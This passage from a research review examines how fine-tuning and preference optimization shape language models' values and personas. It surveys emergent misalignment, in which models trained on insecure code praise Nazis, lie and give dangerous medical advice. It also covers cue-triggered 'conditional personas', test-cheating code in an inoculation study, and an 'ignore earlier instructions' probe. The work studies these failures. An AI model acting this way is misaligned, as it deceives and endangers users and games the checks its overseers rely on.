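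Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. These shifts matched the datasets' own leanings, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions.

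The speed suggests that the base model could already express each stance and that fine-tuning changed its default. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the base model already had the finished assistant's priorities, because the same base model ended up with different ones. Some of the neutrality may also come from the way the model replies, since a polite refusal to take sides counts as neutral whatever the model would otherwise favour.

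Bhatia and colleagues found that later preference optimization with two popular datasets changed little, though this understates some of their results. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they contain little information about values. But on climate change, one method raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and another by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

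To test preference optimization on clearer data, the team wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When training rewarded support for immigration, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate scoring model, raised supportive answers by 53 points, while a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model left them almost unchanged. When training rewarded opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way. So the small effect of common preference data comes partly from the data and partly from the training method.

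*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* had found that preference optimization, not supervised fine-tuning, weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors most. The findings are compatible because that study measured how much steering could change a model's behavior, while this one measured the model's responses without steering.

### The same base model can take either side

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and trained base models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. They then measured agreement with the first group as n₁/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's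 majority answer, respectively.

After supervised fine-tuning, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 in copies of the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. On questions covered in training, the models also exaggerated any imbalance in the data. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities of all the answers, so it can't be fully explained by models always giving their most likely answer, which would turn a learned 70% preference into 100%. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

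Scores on general tasks did not change systematically with the mixture of opinions, so a developer could change which side a model took without making it noticeably more or less capable.

Once a model had a preference, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed it, but DPO on the same data left it largely in place. For some starting models, no mixture of data restored balance if training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common in work on reasoning. Later training can therefore sometimes change the values a model learns in supervised fine-tuning, but doing so may be hard.

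Models with the same final opinions could also differ in how firmly they held them, which a test of those opinions alone would miss. The researchers told models that leaned Democratic at the end of two-stage training to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for those that had already leaned Democratic and only 2% for those that had leaned Republican.

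Values can pass from one model to another through training that seems to concern only ability. Researchers had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary task questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on some of their teachers' leanings, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

In these experiments, Liu and colleagues started from base models but did not measure the models' own opinions before training, partly because a model first had to learn to answer with an option number. This is a common difficulty with the claim about defaults, since a base model may have no stable way of answering as itself.

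### What happens to the other characters

Post-training also changes how a model simulates people other than the Assistant. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues gave base and post-trained models short descriptions of people and asked the models to choose between two answers. They then changed one attribute, for example from high to low risk tolerance, and measured how far the log-odds of the answers moved. The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

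The simplest possibility is that training multiplies every attribute's effect by the same number g, so an effect of x in the base model becomes g·x. All the differences between characters would then grow or shrink by the same factor. In three model families where the training stages could be separated, this rule's prediction error after supervised fine-tuning was 63% to 97% of the error from assuming that training had changed nothing. After DPO, it was only 22% to 31%.

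Fine-tuning changed some differences between characters more than others, while DPO mostly strengthened or weakened them together. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning increased the effect of most attributes but reduced the effect of gender. This is difficult to explain if post-training only chooses among fixed characters, because the prompt had already specified the character. But the effects generally kept their direction, and giving each attribute its own multiplier only modestly improved predictions on new questions. The study concerns characters that a user describes, so its results don't show what the Assistant itself values.

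### Leanings that survive post-training

Base models can be flexible and still have leanings. Developers often build reward models, which score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, by training a language model on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models made from Llama favoured words related to agency (roughly, acting and achieving for oneself), while those made from Gemma favoured words related to communion (getting on with others). The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to words. These leanings therefore existed before post-training, but favouring certain words is far from having an ordered set of priorities.

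Comparisons of finished models suggest the opposite. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared two assistants, Llama and Hermes, that different developers built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. Their preferences over fifteen outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, while the Llama assistant had a correlation of 0.60 with DeepSeek's unrelated model. But Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, so its results are noisy, and its correlation with every model was low.

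*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Instruction tuning moved Llama towards allowing people their preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms. If post-training always brought out the same assistant already present in the base model, we would expect these models to change in more similar ways.

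### The coin flip and the missing role models

In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues took the tasks from an earlier measurement of the assistant's preferences. The coin's result was in the user's message, although post-training is almost entirely on the Assistant's replies.

The base model's prediction of 50% is correct for a fair coin whatever its Assistant values, so it doesn't show whether the Assistant objected to poisoning a city's water. A base model given the fourteen conversations from 2021 might well refuse the poisoning task and still predict the coin correctly. The test does show that post-training made the Assistant's preferences influence more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the network itself acquired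 the preferences and that the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes. Researchers could test the base model's default by letting its Assistant choose between the two tasks, using a prompt that leaves the Assistant's character unspecified.

Even strong supporters of persona selection don't expect pretraining to supply every value a developer wants. Marks and colleagues point out that some desirable traits are rare in both real people and fictional characters. For example, an AI assistant might need to be comfortable with being switched off or modified, work with many copies of itself, and accept having no lasting memory. Many fictional AIs are also villains. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding suitable characters to the training data, and they see the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude partly as an attempt to create one. If a future base model simulates an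 assistant that accepts being shut down, researchers will need to check whether its developers wrote that assistant into the data.

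## Experiments that change dispositions and abilities separately

Suppose a medical chatbot starts giving dangerous advice after further training. It may have lost some medical knowledge, or it may still know the safe answer but no longer give it. A test of its advice alone can't distinguish these cases. The cleanest experiment tries to change only the model's disposition or only its ability, and measures both before and after. It also includes a second model trained on the same questions with good answers, because almost any narrow training can make a model slightly worse at other things.

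### Insecure code and general malice

Betley and colleagues came close to this design in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

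The original study also used two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Training on either dataset did not make the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the teaching version contained the same flawed code, practice at writing such code can't by itself have caused the misalignment.

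The effect on ability is harder to determine. The misaligned models scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. The original model scored higher, but a model that knows the truth and has started to lie would also do badly. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used two exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code lowered its scores somewhat, but so did fine-tuning on secure code, which doesn't cause misalignment. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't explain the change in behavior.

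Even a model with severe emergent misalignment usually behaves well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports, using 168 questions on other subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

Such rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark meant to standardize the measurement. It has 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. It scores capability, coherence and refusals separately.

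Refusals need this separate treatment because they can distort the result. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent replies, of which 40 are refusals and 15 are bad. If the prompts request dangerous content, EMERGE counts refusals as good conduct, so the misconduct rate is 15%. If the prompts are factual questions, a refusal is neither true nor false, so EMERGE leaves refusals out and the rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

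Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so the rate alone is a poor guide to what kind of character a model has acquired.

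### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect was not limited to code. Training the model on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number per answer, which is very little information for building a malicious character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

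Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most after the bad fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

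Steering with the feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it get more facts wrong, so conduct and knowledge can be changed partly separately. Steering with a different feature, linked to sarcasm and satire, did cause factual errors. A model can therefore do worse on a test of knowledge because it is playing a sarcastic character, without having forgotten anything.

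*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open-weight models. Steering single features made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that the bad character comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes it more prominent.

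The change can be easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues cut its misalignment to 0.1% by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. The same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that almost instant recovery in its own experiments was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers removed that difference, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Researchers should therefore match the lengths before treating a fast recovery as evidence that the old character was intact.

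### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two teams found in 2025 that a small change to the training prompts can prevent most of this spread. In this method, called inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on flawed answers adds an instruction that requests the flaw, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written entirely in capital letters. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was instead to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

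The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. The loss on the choice of language is −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits, without the instruction and about 0.01 bits with it. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters less surprising, so the model still learns them.

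The same method worked on insecure code. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training prompt, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code and kept writing it after the instruction was removed. But it very rarely gave misaligned answers on other subjects. Its MMLU and GPQA scores were about the same as those of models trained without the instruction. A similarly worded placebo instruction that didn't mention any flaw had no such benefit.

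These results fit the account in *the persona selection model*, where a flaw is evidence of a bad author only if nobody requested it. Likewise, a woman hired to test a building's locks uses a burglar's skills, but we don't expect her to steal. A model can therefore learn to do something without becoming the kind of character that would do it unprompted.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the instruction "You are Bob." This limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. A matching instruction for Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well. So what a model learns from an example seems to depend partly on what it already associates with the speaker.

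The insecure-code experiment separates a narrow habit from a broader change of character, which isn't quite the same as separating disposition from ability. GPT-4.1 could presumably write insecure code before the training, so it kept a habit rather than a new ability.

In a different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured skill and misconduct separately. They trained a Qwen 2 base model on programming solutions that cheated by working only for the test shown in the prompt. For example, if the test expected 5 as the sum of 2 and 3, a cheating program could return 5 every time. They counted a solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests, and as cheating if it passed only the visible one.

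Inoculation produced a larger share of correct solutions and a smaller share of cheating ones than ordinary training on the same answers. With two of the four instructions Wichers and colleagues tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheating solution. They think the model learned from these examples to follow instructions and write properly formed code. Much of the gain was probably elicitation, because the examples contained no honest solutions that could have taught the model new methods.

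Their sycophancy experiment, in which a small Gemma model learned to solve arithmetic problems from examples where the user was always right, had less tidy results. Most instructions to assume the user was right made the model agree less often with users who were later wrong, and slightly lowered its accuracy on the trained task. But one instruction was much less effective when it told the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution was correct. The two wordings imply almost the same thing about the speaker, so the difference is hard to explain by character alone.

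### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation and similar remedies often hide misalignment. They asked the usual questions in a form that resembled the training data. These are some of the rates of misaligned answers:

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes and the rest safe | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions mentioning the sea, seafood or fishing |
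| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when told to format the answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the user mentions preparing a class |

The last row weakens the original comparison between requested and unrequested flaws. GPT-4.1 apparently did learn some malice from the teaching version, but showed it only when reminded of the training. With the same reminder, GPT-4o showed hardly any, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero.

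Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved when the system prompt was innocent, such as one describing a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning. In one test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the training instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the model had trained on its own answers and 21.6% when it had trained on another model's.

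Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how much weight each character gets, as long as that weight can depend on the prompt. Inoculation still greatly reduces misconduct in ordinary use, but finding no misconduct on ordinary questions shows only that the model's disposition is good in that setting.

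### Could the opposite result have counted too?

Emergent misalignment persuaded several researchers, including Marks, to take personas more seriously. A critic of the persona selection view objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as well. Secure code is difficult to write, and most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained rather than malicious. If the model fine-tuned on insecure code had stayed kind, supporters could have used this fact to claim the result as evidence for their view.

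Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of them, for no apparent reason, insert a command that lets anyone read and change a file. In another example, the model processes data from a user with a tool whose documentation warns against doing so. The critic answered that hurried programmers do such things every day, and that malicious ones are so rare that even egregious code is usually innocent. Marks responded that the rarity of malice affects the model both before and after training, so the evidence for personas is the increase in malicious answers over the original model.

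A calculation helps to sort this out. If training works like Bayesian updating, then after n examples the odds of a malicious author against a careless one are

prior odds × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, malicious) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, careless)

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the code written in reply, and Π means that we multiply the ratios for all the examples. Suppose there is one malicious programmer for every 999 careless ones, and each example is ten times as likely from the malicious one. The probability of malice is about 1% after one example, 50% after three and 99.9% after six. With 6,000 examples, the base rate that the critic emphasizes hardly matters. But if each example is slightly more likely from a careless programmer, the same formula makes malice almost impossible. Everything depends on a ratio that neither side had measured.

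The formula also can't describe training exactly. If it did, a ratio above one would make the model malicious almost all the time, but misaligned models still answer most questions well.

In Marks's second example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. A 19th-century author is far more likely to use those names than a modern one, so supporters of persona selection could hardly have claimed the opposite result as a success, which would have been easier with the first example. The critic admitted that this case was difficult to explain away, though some obscure group of modern enthusiasts might also use the old names.

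The critic was right that predictions made in advance would be much better evidence. To make a useful one, researchers would have to say which characters they were considering and how likely each was to have written the training answers. They could estimate this before any fine-tuning by describing a careless programmer and a malicious one to the base model and measuring the probability it gives to the flawed code in each case. They would then state which traits should become more common, by roughly how much compared with a model trained on good answers, and what result would count against the prediction.

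Tan and colleagues trained a model on a dataset that contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused some emergent misalignment. The instruction describing a malicious assistant prevented most of the misalignment, so the model may have associated odd tastes with malice. But few people would have predicted this, and an explanation that identifies the right character only after the result is known could fit almost any result. Supporters of this kind of explanation would probably not have predicted OpenAI's finding that stories about well-behaved AI did little to improve later conduct in chats.

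Some prediction is already possible without personas. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. A persona-based forecast would be impressive if it beat this kind of statistical prediction, especially on a new dataset.

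### Does a skill carry over to another manner?

Inoculation is useful only if a model that learns a skill under one instruction can still use it under another. A developer who tells a model to cheat during training wants the model to keep its programming skill when told to be honest. If we describe the model as a mixture of personas, however, training might improve one persona's answers without improving the others'.

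Researchers tested this in 2026 with simple manners of answering in place of whole characters. They chose three tasks that the models could do poorly or not at all beforehand, so that training would have to teach something new:

- In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best continuation from a given position.
- In a table task, it looked up two symbols to get two numbers, subtracted the smaller from the larger, and looked up the colour for the result. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction.
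- In a quiz, it answered questions about events in 2024, many of which were too recent to be in its training data.

The experiment used three pairs of manners: bold or plain type for the answer, a hesitant or confident tone, and step-by-step reasoning or a direct answer. In each run, the researchers taught the model one task in one manner and another task in the opposite manner. For example, a model might learn the table task in bold and the quiz in plain type. The researchers then asked it to do each task in the manner it had learned for the other.

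They measured the result as a performance gap, which is 0 if the model does equally well in both manners and 1 if it can't do the task at all in the new one. They also measured adherence, the share of answers that used the requested manner, and left out results from any point in training after adherence fell below 50%.

On the quiz and the table task, the skill carried over almost completely between bold and plain type and between hesitant and confident answers, with a small gap on the slightly harder table task. But a model that learned the quiz answers with step-by-step reasoning had growing difficulty giving them directly, although recalling a fact shouldn't require reasoning.

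Chess produced substantial gaps even for typeface and tone. Late in training, the model kept improving in the manner it practised while getting worse in the other. Bold type doesn't help anyone play chess, so the model may have learned the moves and the manner as one combined habit, which would be a problem for inoculation on difficult tasks. But chess answers were also longer than the others, so difficulty may not be the cause.

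The experiment has other limits. Adherence fell fastest on chess, so there are almost no chess results for the comparison between reasoning and direct answers, and the chess results for typeface cover only an early part of the run. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, while developers teach many difficult skills by reinforcement learning. A typeface is also much simpler than a character, and a model might share its skills between two typefaces either more easily or less easily than between an honest persona and a dishonest one.

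Models often kept using the manner they had learned with a task, even when told to use the other one. Similarly, a model trained to cheat under instruction might keep cheating at programming after its developer removes the instruction, while behaving well elsewhere. For example, Tan and colleagues' inoculated models kept writing insecure code without being asked.

### When a disposition raises ability

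Reasoning step by step is a way of answering, so whether a model does it by default is a disposition. But it also affects how many problems the model solves. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right when it reasons step by step and 30% when it answers immediately, and it reasons step by step on 20% of its attempts. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%.

Now suppose that in each round of training the model learns to reproduce the mix of long and short attempts found among its own correct answers. Long attempts succeed more often, so their share grows:

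| Round | Attempts with long reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 83% | 71% |

Accuracy rises by 31 percentage points, although neither kind of attempt becomes more reliable. Researchers would report a gain in ability if they looked only at the scores, or a change in style if they looked only at the answers.

Researchers can separate a model's disposition to reason at length from its ability to reason well by making it reason at length both before and after training and comparing its accuracy. If the trained model is no better, training changed only how often it reasons. If it is better at the same length, its reasoning has improved too. But better reasoning may consist partly of tendencies, such as checking a result at the right moment. Hybrid models that steer a base model have recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning,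 which suggests that it often does.

Dispositions and abilities are harder to separate when a model can use a skill only in one style of response. The model that learned quiz answers with written reasoning had trouble giving them directly, so training it to be brief would have removed some of its ability to answer. There would be no single measure of how much it knew regardless of style, because its score would depend on whether the test allowed written reasoning.

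Tendencies and abilities also overlap in the mathematics of measurement. In the model of test results proposed by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the difference is that a tendency can be too strong. If longer reasoning always helped, the tendency to reason at length would have no upper limit and would follow the same curve as an ability. In practice there is a limit, because a model can run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. The tendency therefore looks like an ability when the token allowance is generous, but makes the model fail when the allowance is tight.
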